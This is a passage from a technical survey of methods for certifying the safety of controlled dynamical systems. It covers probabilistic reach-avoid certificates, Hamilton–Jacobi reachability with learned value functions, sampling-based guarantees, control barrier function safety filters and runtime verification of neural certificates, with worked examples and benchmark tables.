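Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. For a network that computes max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2·max(0, −x₁ + x₂), the usual bound is the largest total effect of one input on the hidden units (4 + 1 = 5) times the largest output weight (2), or 10. But the first hidden unit, which has the input weight of 4, counts only half as much in the output as the second. Halving its contribution to the sum reduces the first factor to ½ · 4 + 1 = 3 and the bound to 6.

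Writing max(0, z) as ½z + ½|z| improves the bound further. For the ½z part, the two layers combine into the linear function 2x₁ + x₂, whose constant is 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4, which is exact for this network. Computing such a bound for the networks in the experiments took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a program that searches for the exact constant, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound.

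A third change saves computation by refining the grid only where needed. If a grid point violates a condition, W is wrong, and the verifier returns the point to training as a counterexample. If the point fails only because of the allowance for the surrounding cell, the verifier splits that cell.

The table compares these methods with the ordinary certificates, which Badings and colleagues reimplemented on the same computer. Each entry gives the highest probability for which at least eight of ten runs succeeded within 30 minutes, and the average time. The highest probability they tried was 99.9999%.

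| Task | State variables | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999%, 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80%, 721 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Two obstacles | 2 | 80%, 252 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999%, 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99%, 400 s |

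With logarithms, proving a higher probability takes little extra time. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 at 99.9999%. The method reached 99.9999% with logarithms alone on three of the four tasks with two state variables, but never with the tighter Lipschitz constants alone. The harder layout needed both. Dimension still limits the method. On a task with four state variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

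Hardly anyone knows the distribution of real disturbances precisely enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Badings and colleagues leave robustness against errors in the system's equations to future work. In the linear benchmark, the disturbance moves the first state variable by at most 0.01 per step, and the unsafe set is 1.15 away. A worst-case analysis might prove safety there without using probabilities.

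### Continuous time

In continuous time, the usual model of a random disturbance is a stochastic differential equation. For one state variable it has the form dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dw. Over a short time h, the state moves by f·h plus a normally distributed random amount with variance g²h. The expected rate of change of V is then

f·V′ + ½g²·V″.

The second term appears because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards. As before, V must be non-negative, at most 1 on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe ones. If the expected rate of change is negative outside the goal and the unsafe set, the system reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The theorem comes from *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025).

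For example, let dx = −x dt + x dw, with starting states from 0.5 to 1, goal x ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states x ≥ 10. For V = x², the expected rate of change is −2x² + x² = −x². V is at most 1 on the starting states and 100 at the edge of the unsafe set, so the probability of success is at least 99%. For V = x³ the two terms cancel, so this function narrowly fails. An exponent of 2.9 gives a lower bound of 99.87%, while the true probability from x = 1 is 99.91%.

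Neustroev and colleagues first train V on samples and then verify it on a grid. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) merges the two steps. The method divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on V and its expected rate of change over each cell. The training loss is the total amount by which these bounds violate the conditions, so a loss of zero proves V valid without a separate verifier. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions comfortably. V must have second derivatives, so the networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

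The table gives results for a system with noise proportional to the state, at p = 95%.

| State variables | Kong and colleagues | Neustroev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 607 cells, 14 s | 92,911 cells, 54 s |
| 3 | 7,319 cells, 11 min | out of memory |
| 4 | 61,228 cells, 71 min | not tried |
| 5 | 342,208 cells, 32 h | not tried |

On a pendulum, the new method used about a fifth as many cells but took more than three times as long. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together, again for 95%. This took five minutes for a pendulum, four hours for a chaotic system with three state variables, and 23 hours for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. These controllers all succeeded every time in simulation.

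For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues offer a variant that drops the cells. It samples up to a million states and uses a linear program to choose the weights of the network's last layer so that the conditions hold at every sample. With ten state variables, this took 94 seconds and gave a nominal probability above 99.99%. Under the theorem behind the method, the conditions hold, with high confidence, except on a set containing at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. This is much weaker than a reach-avoid guarantee, which needs the conditions to hold everywhere, as they acknowledge. The exceptional set could also be wide. If the samples are uniform over a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube containing 0.013% of the volume has sides 41% as long.

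### Longer tasks and deadlines

Many tasks have several legs, such as a robot collecting a part at A and then delivering it to B without entering the unsafe set. Suppose one certificate proves that the robot completes the first leg safely with probability at least 99%, and another proves the same for the second leg from every state in A. The disturbances on the two legs are independent, so the robot completes the task with probability at least 0.99² ≈ 98%. For ten such legs the bound is about 90%, and for a patrol that never ends it tends to zero as the number of legs grows.

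A patrol needs a different pair of functions. The first is a stochastic barrier certificate, which shows that with probability at least p the robot never leaves a safe region. The second is non-negative and falls by at least ε on average at every state in that region outside the charging station. It can't fall forever, so a robot that stays in the region keeps returning to the station with probability 1. Together the functions prove that, with probability at least p, the robot stays safe and patrols forever.

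Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) treat a much larger class of such requirements in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*. An omega-regular requirement is one that a finite automaton can check by reading an infinite trajectory, such as "visit the station infinitely often" or "after every alarm, eventually return to base". Badings and colleagues note that the paper's practical algorithm depends on restrictive assumptions. Neustroev and colleagues cover reach-avoid-stay, but only for an already fixed controller and only in examples with two state variables.

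Some of these requirements cannot be met with any useful probability. If the disturbances are Gaussian and act at every state, one can always be large enough to push the system out of a bounded safe set. Even if the chance of this is only one in a million per step, a system that takes ten steps a second has about a 42% chance of staying safe for a day, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Reach-avoid specifications avoid this problem because they end when the system reaches its target, but specifications that run longer need a deadline.

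Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, build the deadline into the certificate. They start from the probability of success within k steps, which is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere, it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it is the expected probability, after one step, of success within k − 1 steps. For the robot in the wind, starting 1 m from the dock with three steps left, this gives 2/3 for an immediate arrival plus 1/3 · 4/9 for a gust followed by two steps in the right direction, or about 81%.

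On a continuous state space nobody can tabulate these values, so the certificate is a sequence of functions R₀, R₁, …, R_H, one for each number of remaining steps up to the deadline H. Each R must be non-negative and satisfy the rules above up to some slack:

- Rᵢ ≤ 1 + αᵢ in the goal and Rᵢ ≤ αᵢ in the unsafe set;
- R₀ ≤ α₀ at the remaining states;
- at those states, for i ≥ 1, Rᵢ is at most the expected next value of Rᵢ₋₁, plus αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ;
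- R_H ≥ γ at every starting state.

By induction on the number of steps, the probability of success by the deadline is at least γ − α_H − (β₁ + … + β_H). The slack is needed because the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the goal when no steps remain, and a continuous function can't match that jump exactly.

If the system and the controller are polynomial, sum-of-squares programming can find all the functions in one convex problem. Neural-network controllers don't fit this scheme directly, for the reasons given in an earlier section. Using a separate polynomial for each step allows lower degrees, but in the worst case the computation grows with the cube of the number of polynomials. A deadline of 20 steps requires 21 polynomials, which in the worst case take 21³ = 9,261 times as much computation as a single polynomial.

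Mazouz and colleagues also propose using a single function R for all steps. As printed, its conditions do not ensure that the system reaches the goal. If the state never moves, the expected next value of R equals R, so a function that is 1 on the starting states and 0 on the unsafe ones satisfies every condition, and success is wrongly certified with probability 1. The single-function version omits the requirement on R₀ that a system outside the goal with no steps left counts as having failed. The certificate of Žikelić and colleagues also uses one function for all steps, but its fixed decrease ε rules out a system that stands still.

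## Learned value functions that mark the safe starting states

The methods so far take the starting states as given and check whether the system succeeds from them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the starting states from which some controller can meet the specification. It gives each state a value, the best outcome that control can guarantee against the worst disturbance, and the sign of this value shows whether the state is one of them.

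### Two recursions

Let c be a function of the state x that is positive exactly outside the unsafe set, such as the distance to that set, and let r be a function of x that is positive exactly in the goal. At each step the controller picks an input u, the disturbance d takes its worst value within a known limit, and the next state is f(x, u, d).

For the avoid problem, start with A₀(x) = c(x) and compute

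Aₖ₊₁(x) = min{ c(x), max_u min_d Aₖ(f(x, u, d)) }.

Aₖ(x) is the lowest value c reaches over the next k steps from state x when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. If Aₖ(x) is positive, some controller keeps the system safe for those k steps.

For the reach-avoid problem, start with V₀(x) = min{c(x), r(x)} and compute

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), max_u min_d Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) } }.

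Vₖ(x) is positive exactly when some controller reaches the goal within k steps without first entering the unsafe set. Its structure resembles the deadline recursion of Mazouz and colleagues, but it uses the worst case instead of the average.

In continuous time, the avoid recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, which gives the method its name:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), c(x) − V } = 0, with V = c at the final time.

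At each state and time, V either stays constant along the best trajectory or equals the current value of c. The best input maximises ∇V · f, so the value function also supplies a controller.

### An example in one dimension

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use the system

x(k+1) = 1.01x(k) + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5.

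The goal is x < −1 and the unsafe set is x ≤ −2, so we can take r = −1 − x and c = x + 2, both cut off at ±10 to keep them bounded.

To reach the goal, the controller pushes left with u = −1, and the worst disturbance pushes right with d = 0.5. The next state is then 1.01x − 0.005, so the distance from 0.5 grows by 1% per step. A state to the left of 0.5 moves left until it enters the goal, while a state at 0.5 or above never gets there. Working through the recursion, Vₖ is positive for

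−2 < x < 0.5 − 1.5/1.01ᵏ.

The right-hand limit is −1 for k = 0 and about −0.05 for k = 100, and it tends to 0.5 as k increases. The reach-avoid set is therefore −2 < x < 0.5.

The controller pushes right to avoid the unsafe set forever, and the worst disturbance pushes left. The next state is then 1.01x + 0.005, so the distance from −0.5 grows by 1% per step. States at or above −0.5 stay safe, and all others eventually fall below −2. Every goal state is below −0.5, so no controller can guarantee reach-avoid-stay from any state, although the system can meet the reach-avoid specification from every state between −2 and 0.5.

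### A wrong function that satisfies the equation

Without a time limit, the reach-avoid value V satisfies the recursion with V on both sides. In the example, V is about 0.5 just to the left of x = 0.5 and drops to −1.5 at x = 0.5. Changing V to 0.4 at every state from 0.5 upwards gives another function that satisfies the equation exactly, because whatever the controller does there, the worst disturbance leads to another state with value 0.4. But this function is positive at states from which the system can never reach the goal. A network trained to satisfy the equation could therefore do so with zero error and still be wrong about infinitely many states.

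Earlier work dealt with this by solving a series of modified equations that approach the original one. Li and colleagues instead build a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 into the value itself:

V(x) = max_u min_d min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γV(f(x, u, d)) } }.

Applying the right-hand side to two functions that differ by at most s gives functions that differ by at most γs, so the equation has only one bounded solution. That solution is positive on exactly the reach-avoid set. If one step of the system stretches distances between states by a factor of at most L, and γL < 1, the value function is also Lipschitz, which makes it easier for a network to learn. In the example, γL < 1 requires γ < 0.990.

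But the discount makes the sign harder to read. From x = 0, the system needs 111 steps to reach the goal in the worst case, and with γ = 0.95 the value at that state is only about 0.0004. For x ≥ 0.5, the value is exactly zero. A network with an error of 0.001 could get the sign wrong on either side of the boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with a small γ, numerical errors can make late arrivals look like failures.

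### From grids to networks

Traditional methods compute a value function by storing it on a grid of states and updating every grid point at each step. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, a grid over five variables needs 40 gigabytes, and a grid over six needs four terabytes. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five variables.

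DeepReach, a program by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, replaces the grid with a network of sine units that takes the state and time as inputs. The program trains the network to satisfy the differential equation at sampled states and times, an approach called physics-informed learning. The memory it needs depends on the complexity of the value function, not on grid resolution. Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train one network to choose inputs, a second to choose disturbances that work against the first, and a third to estimate the value of each combination of state, input and disturbance.

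Training makes the equation hold approximately, on average, at sampled states, but a guarantee needs a bound on the error at every state. If a learned value violates the discounted equation by at most δ everywhere, it differs from the true value by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ for γ = 0.95. For this bound to guarantee the correct sign at x = 0 in the example, δ would have to be below 0.00002.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) obtains such a bound for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It uses the same kind of learn-and-check loop as the docking proofs, in which an SMT solver searches for a state and time at which the network violates the equation by more than a set amount. Once the solver finds none, the error bound gives one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie inside it. The method takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally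 Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) also aims to formally verify such networks.

*ConDR* (2026) shifts the equation that defines the training target by a margin, so that the network's errors tend to be cautious, such as marking a safe state as unsafe. Training is still approximate, so the network needs a separate check.

### Lower bounds from simulation

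In February 2025 Tomlin presented the slides *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which describe two ways to certify part of a learned reach-avoid set. The details are in the paper by Li and colleagues. Both methods use the learned policy to find a sequence of inputs, then prove that this sequence works for a whole neighbourhood of starting states, without verifying the value network.

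The faster method has three steps.

1. Simulate the learned policy from a state x̄₀ without disturbances, and record the states x̄ₜ and the inputs.
2. Bound how far any other trajectory can stray if it uses the same inputs, starts within ε of x̄₀, and meets disturbances of size at most e. If one step multiplies a difference in state by at most L and a difference in disturbance by at most M, the distance after t steps is at most Δₜ = Lᵗε + Me(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).
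3. Subtract Δₜ, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of r and c, from r(x̄ₜ) and c(x̄ₜ). If the reduced r is positive at some step and the reduced c is positive up to and including that step, the whole neighbourhood belongs to the reach-avoid set.

The learned policy may be far from optimal. A poor policy only makes the certified set smaller.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the policy always pushes left. From a single starting state, the trajectories under all possible disturbances fill a band of width 1.01ᵗ − 1 after t steps. The whole band has to fit between −2 and −1 at some step, but after 70 steps it is too wide. The method therefore certifies only starts between −2 and about −0.26, or 70% of the true set. It misses the other 30% because it requires every trajectory to be in the goal at the same step, although the specification allows each one to arrive at its own time.

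The other method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation that can handle limits on the length of a vector, such as a maximum disturbance of 0.1 m/s². It encloses the possible trajectories between linear bounds and computes the worst value of each goal and safety condition within them. This avoids the loss from the Lipschitz constants of r and c, but takes longer. Both methods' computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, and both ran ten times a second in the experiments.

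Li and colleagues tested them on two systems, one with 12 state variables and one with 10. In the first, a small drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate and avoid the air pushed down by the other's propellers. The other drone's acceleration is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In the second, a car overtakes another while a third approaches from the opposite direction. The table gives the share of sampled starting states from which the learned policy succeeded under random disturbances.

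| Starts sampled from | Drone race | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the learned reach-avoid set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| the part certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

The learned set for the drones was too large, since 11% of its starts failed even without a worst-case disturbance. Li and colleagues plot how much of it they certified but don't give a percentage. The slides describe the methods as "conservative by design". In 50 flights with real drones from certified starts, the drone overtook every time, not counting a few crashes that the researchers attributed to low batteries or failures of the motion-tracking cameras.

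The certificate covers only the recorded inputs. If the network were reacting to measurements during the flight, it would choose slightly different inputs from a slightly different start, and the proof does not apply to those. An operator who wants the full guarantee has to replay the recorded inputs.

All of this assumes that f is known. Another part of Tomlin's presentation drops that assumption for systems small enough to solve directly. Measured velocities and a bound on how quickly the dynamics vary from state to state give a guaranteed underestimate of max_u ∇V · f, which in turn gives a guaranteed underestimate of the safe set. Choi and colleagues apply this to a model of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, using its airspeed and flight path angle.

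### Guarantees over sampled states

For DeepReach, Lin and Bansal settle for a statistical guarantee. Let S be the set of starting states that the network marks as safe. They draw N independent states from S, simulate the learned policy from each and count the failures, k. They then choose ε and β so that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if each start fails with probability ε. The theorem then reads: with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of samples, a new state drawn from S in the same way is unsafe with probability at most ε.

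With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires about 368,400 simulations, regardless of the number of state variables. Grid methods lack this advantage in high dimensions.

Lin and Bansal derive the result in two ways, by scenario optimisation and by conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation takes a condition that should hold with high probability and requires it only at random samples, some of which it may discard. Conformal prediction uses a set of test cases to calibrate how often a model's output will be wrong. They prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, so the two methods give the same bound here.

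An earlier version of their method allowed no failures, so a few bad states could force it to discard most of the safe set. For three vehicles that must not collide, with nine state variables in total, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on the outcomes of simulations, which brings its values closer to what the policy achieves. The table shows the certified volumes at 99.99%.

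| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | none | 0.19 |

Only the last task is a reach-avoid problem, and there the original network was too inaccurate to certify anything at this level.

The guarantee concerns the share of S that is unsafe, not any particular state. If a vehicle's usual starting states make up 0.01% of S, every one of them could be unsafe and the guarantee could still hold. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly notes that a set that contains a future sample with the promised probability may still be far from containing every reachable state. Sampling also has trouble with adversarial disturbances, because each simulation needs a particular disturbance and nobody knows in advance which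 one is worst. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, combine sampling with the lower bound of Li and colleagues for the drone race. They replace the formula for Δₜ with the largest deviation observed among 158 pairs of neighbouring starts, aiming for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. During the race, the program also samples around the nearest edge of the certified set to extend it. The learned policy flies the drone inside the certified regions, and a planner takes over elsewhere. This combination won more often than any alternative in 500 simulated starts, but it took an average of 126 milliseconds to compute each step, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control actions.

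As Smith and colleagues stress, the bounds hold for the distribution they sampled from, not for the states the drone meets in flight. The bound for the offline certificate is also weak because it only limits pairs that are both certified and unsafe to 10% of all sampled pairs. If the certified set made up a tenth of the sampled region, all of it could be unsafe. The proof also treats a bound that holds with 90% probability at each step as if it held at all 30 steps together. If the paper's formula counted one unknown per step, it would require about 740 samples instead of 158.

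Statistical guarantees can also apply to certificates. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) learn certificates for safety, reachability and reach-avoid from recorded trajectories, without a model of the system. Their specifications have a deadline, so a safety certificate may rise along a trajectory. For example, if the certificate is at most 0 at the start and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and the deadline is ten steps away, it may rise by any amount less than 0.1 per step.

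With high confidence, a new trajectory from the same source will satisfy the certificate's conditions with at least a stated probability. That probability depends on how few of the recorded trajectories would have produced the same certificate on their own. If ten out of a thousand would have been enough, the other 990 in effect served as tests, so Rickard and colleagues need no separate test data.

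### When a value function is a barrier function

A discrete-time control barrier function h is negative on the unsafe set, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some input u leads to a next state f(x, u) with h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), for a fixed α between 0 and 1. A controller that starts where h(x) ≥ 0 can therefore keep the system safe by choosing an input that satisfies this inequality at each step.

The exact avoid value without a time limit, A, is such a function. Its recursion implies that A(x) is at most max_u min_d A(f(x, u, d)), so some input always prevents A from falling, even under the worst disturbance. Subtracting a small positive constant from A makes the result negative on the whole unsafe set, including its edge. The reach-avoid value does not qualify because, in the one-dimensional example, it is positive throughout the goal, although no controller can keep the system safe when it starts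 there.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns against calling a function a control barrier function before checking that a suitable input exists within the machine's limits. Until then it is only a candidate. For example, a vehicle's distance from a wall is a candidate that fails, because a vehicle that is close and fast cannot stop in time. The braking-distance condition from the cruise-control proof gives the largest set that works. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute such sets automatically in low dimensions.

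Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce barrier functions. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the run at the first unsafe one. From a state where the system can stay safe forever, the best possible discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ). If every other state leads to failure within H steps, the value of those states is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), which leaves a gap of γᴴ/(1 − γ) between the two kinds of state. If a learned value function has an error below half this gap at every state, subtracting a suitable threshold turns it into a control barrier function.

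For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the permitted error is about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. For H = 500 it is 0.33, so the condition is easy to meet only if systems that are bound to fail do so quickly.

Tan and colleagues checked the barrier conditions at sampled states in the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. A plain network scored 493 out of 500 on the task, but the conditions held at only 48% of the states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised that share to 75%, but the share of states it marked as safe fell from 77% to 48%. The task score hardly changed, rising to 500.

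## Checking and correcting a controller while it runs

So far, researchers have mostly tried to prove a controller safe before it runs. Often they can't, because the network is too large or they can't find a certificate in time. An engineer can then put a safety filter between the controller and the machine to correct dangerous control inputs, or run a monitor that checks a certificate only at the states the system is about to reach.

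### Control barrier functions and safety filters

Suppose the system is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and h is a function of the state that is nonnegative on the set we want the system to stay in. (The barrier certificates B of the earlier sections had the opposite sign.) Then h is a control barrier function if at every state in that set some available input u gives

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

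where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. With α(h) = ah and B = −h, this is the earlier condition dB/dt ≤ λB with λ = −a, so h never becomes negative. Orosz and Ames prove the general case by comparing h with the solution of dy/dt = −α(y).

A barrier certificate puts a similar demand on a closed loop whose controller is already fixed. Here the input is still free, and a safety filter uses that freedom. It takes the input k(x) that some nominal controller proposes, and solves

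minimise |u − k(x)|² over the available inputs u that satisfy the condition on dh/dt.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the condition is linear in u. If k(x) satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter does not require knowledge of how the nominal controller works, so that controller can be an unverified network.

### One step in front of a wall

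A robot is p metres from a wall and has velocity v, which is negative when it approaches. Its input is the acceleration u, limited to 5 m/s² either way, so dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The obvious choice h = p doesn't work directly, because its derivative v does not contain u. A high-order control barrier function gets round this by applying the condition twice. It first asks for v ≥ −ap, then treats h₁ = v + ap as the function to protect and asks for dh₁/dt ≥ −ah₁. Written out, this is

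u ≥ −2av − a²p.

Suppose a = 1 and the robot is 8 m away, approaching at 5 m/s, when its controller proposes u = 0. The right-hand side is 10 − 8 = 2, so the filter brakes at 2 m/s².

With a = 5, the filter does not intervene until the same robot is 2 m from the wall. Stopping from 5 m/s takes 2.5 m with full brakes, so a crash is already certain. About 0.05 seconds later, the condition requires more than the brakes' maximum of 5 m/s², and the quadratic program has no solution. In general, if the robot coasts at speed s until the filter intervenes, the required braking peaks at as/e, where e ≈ 2.718. At 5 m/s with these brakes, a must therefore be at most 2.7.

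The robot takes longer to approach the wall when a is small. With a = 1, it starts braking 10 m from the wall and needs about 4.1 seconds to get within 0.5 m of it. A driver who coasted and then braked fully could stop 0.5 m from the wall after 2.4 seconds.

Kim simulated this trade-off for a robot with the same acceleration limit moving among ten round obstacles, and ran each setting 100 times. With a = 1 or 2, the robot never crashed. With a = 5 and a speed limit of 3 m/s, it crashed in 82% of runs. With a = 3 and a speed limit of 2 m/s, it crashed in 31%, although the program always had a solution. The theorem rules out such crashes for a robot that starts in the right set and corrects its input continuously, so the simulation must have departed from those assumptions. Kim also warns that the absence of crashes does not prove a setting valid.

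For the wall, the braking distance from the cruise-control proof solves the problem. While the robot approaches, take h = p − v²/10. Full braking keeps this h constant, so the program has a solution wherever h ≥ 0. With several obstacles, the program can again have no solution, because even if each condition can be satisfied on its own, there may be no single input that satisfies them all.

### Traps, cycles and runaway trajectories

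A filter guarantees only that the system stays in the safe set. Even if the nominal controller brings every trajectory to the origin, the filtered system may not. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what can happen instead.

Any new rest points must lie on the boundary of the safe set. If we control the robot's velocity directly, these points occur where the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle and the filter cancels all of it. Changing α, or describing the same safe set with a different h, does not move these points.

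With the same obstacle of radius 0.8 around (2, 0) and the nominal velocity (−x₁, −kx₂), the filtered robot has a rest point at (2.8, 0), directly behind the obstacle. For k = 1 it is a saddle, and only robots that start exactly on the axis behind the obstacle end up there. Increasing k makes the controller correct sideways errors faster, but above k = 3.5 the pull towards the axis is stronger than the tendency to slide around the obstacle, and the rest point becomes stable. At k = 4, every robot that touches the edge within about 34 degrees of the axis gets stuck there, and there is a saddle at each end of this range.

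Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that this count is typical. If a connected, bounded obstacle in the plane produces only saddles and stable rest points, it produces one more saddle than stable points. The loop argument from the section on obstacles explains why a filter must fail from some starting states. If instead the safe set is bounded and connected, there are as many saddles as stable points, and there may be none of either.

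In three dimensions a trajectory can also circle forever. In their example the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 around (2, 0, 0). The nominal motion shrinks x₁ at rate 1 and x₂ and x₃ at rate 6, while rotating slowly about the x₁ axis. On the far side of the ball, at x₁ = 2.4, the filter cancels everything except the rotation, so the state goes round a circle of radius 0.92. Nearby states on the ball's surface move away from this circle. Those nearer the axis slide to a stable rest point at (3, 0, 0), and those further out get round the ball.

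In the plane, a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out such cycles, and every bounded trajectory then ends at a rest point. For a bounded obstacle, a steep slope also keeps trajectories that start in any chosen bounded set from diverging. But these results assume unlimited inputs, and in the wall example the steep slope required impossible braking.

If the limit itself extends to infinity, a system can respect it and still run away. For example, let

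- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
- dx₂/dt = u

with the requirement x₂ ≥ −1. Without the requirement, u = −4x₁ − 3x₂ brings every state to the origin. With it, x₂ can offset at most 1 unit of growth, so from any start with x₁ > 1 the state goes to infinity, whatever controller respects the limit. The filtered system also has an unwanted rest point at (1, −1). This is a fault in the choice of safe set more than in the filter.

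*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests for linear systems with one linear limit like this. Let A₀ be the matrix of the nominal closed loop and Ã the matrix that governs the motion while the filter corrects the input.

- If Ã has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories are unbounded.
- If Ã is invertible, the origin is the only rest point exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even.
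- If all eigenvalues of Ã have negative real parts and A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue, the origin is globally exponentially stable.

In the example, Ã has the eigenvalues 1 and −a, where a is the slope of α, so it fails immediately. The last test works because its conditions hold exactly when a single quadratic Lyapunov function decreases under both matrices. Finding a nominal gain that meets these conditions is a convex problem. In a simulated aircraft with a roll-rate limit of 0.4 radians per second, a standard optimal-control gain already met them. For a system with a single input, neither the gain nor α affects the first two tests, so retuning them can't make a failing system pass.

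A robot can get stuck more easily at a corner between obstacles than on a smooth edge. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that a rest point is always stable if as many boundaries meet there as there are state variables and their gradients are linearly independent. For example, suppose two disc-shaped obstacles of radius √2 are centred at (−1, 2) and (1, 2). They overlap, and their edges meet at (0, 3) in a notch that faces away from the origin. If the nominal velocity is −x, the filter has to cancel all of it there. A robot that starts beyond the discs, strictly between the rays from the origin through their centres, ends up in the notch and stays there.

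### What can be done about the traps

Most remedies change the nominal controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains it with the filter in place. With one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable rest point to which trajectories from a whole region of starting points converged. After training, all the plotted trajectories reached the origin. An unstable rest point apparently remained, which is the best possible result for linear controllers with such an obstacle.

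For linear systems, *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) chooses the nominal gain so that the filter never has to act, although a steep α may then require an aggressive nominal controller. The filter also never has to act if the safe set is a sublevel set of the nominal controller's Lyapunov function, as Mestres, Chen and colleagues point out, but in that case the Lyapunov function already proves safety by itself.

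Reis and colleagues list several older ideas, such as rotating the Lyapunov function for a single convex obstacle or mapping irregular obstacles to moving balls. Another is to train a network to adjust α during operation to shorten deadlocks. In a plain safety filter, adjusting α can change how a trajectory approaches a rest point, but it can't remove the rest point, because α(0) is always zero.

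### Verifying only what lies ahead

A filter can be relied on only if its h is correct. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking h piece by piece while the system runs, for cases where h is a neural network that nobody has been able to verify. The monitor is given only the system's equations and the limits on the input, and it repeats the following steps.

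1. Read the current state and enclose all states the system could reach within a set time. Because the monitor doesn't know the controller, it allows for every permitted input.
2. If this lookahead region contains no unsafe state, carry on.
3. If it does, search along the line from the current state to an unsafe one for a point where h = 0.
4. Find the piece of the state space around that point on which the network is linear, and check the barrier conditions there, which takes only linear inequalities.
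5. Move on to neighbouring pieces, where one unit has switched on or off, until all relevant boundary pieces in the lookahead region have passed.
6. If a piece fails, hand over to a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The region has to extend far enough to allow for the time the check takes. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, each check finishes within ε seconds, and the fail-safe needs a warning time of T seconds. The verdict on a reading can arrive up to ε seconds later, and the system relies on it until the next verdict, which can arrive up to 2ε seconds after the original reading. The region must therefore cover 2ε + T seconds, which is 5.2 seconds if the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 5 seconds.

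The argument for the method is that a trajectory visits almost none of the state space. A grid with 100 points per direction needs 10¹² points for six state variables, whereas a single path needs about 100. The real saving is smaller because the lookahead region has volume, unlike a path, and grows with the time it covers.

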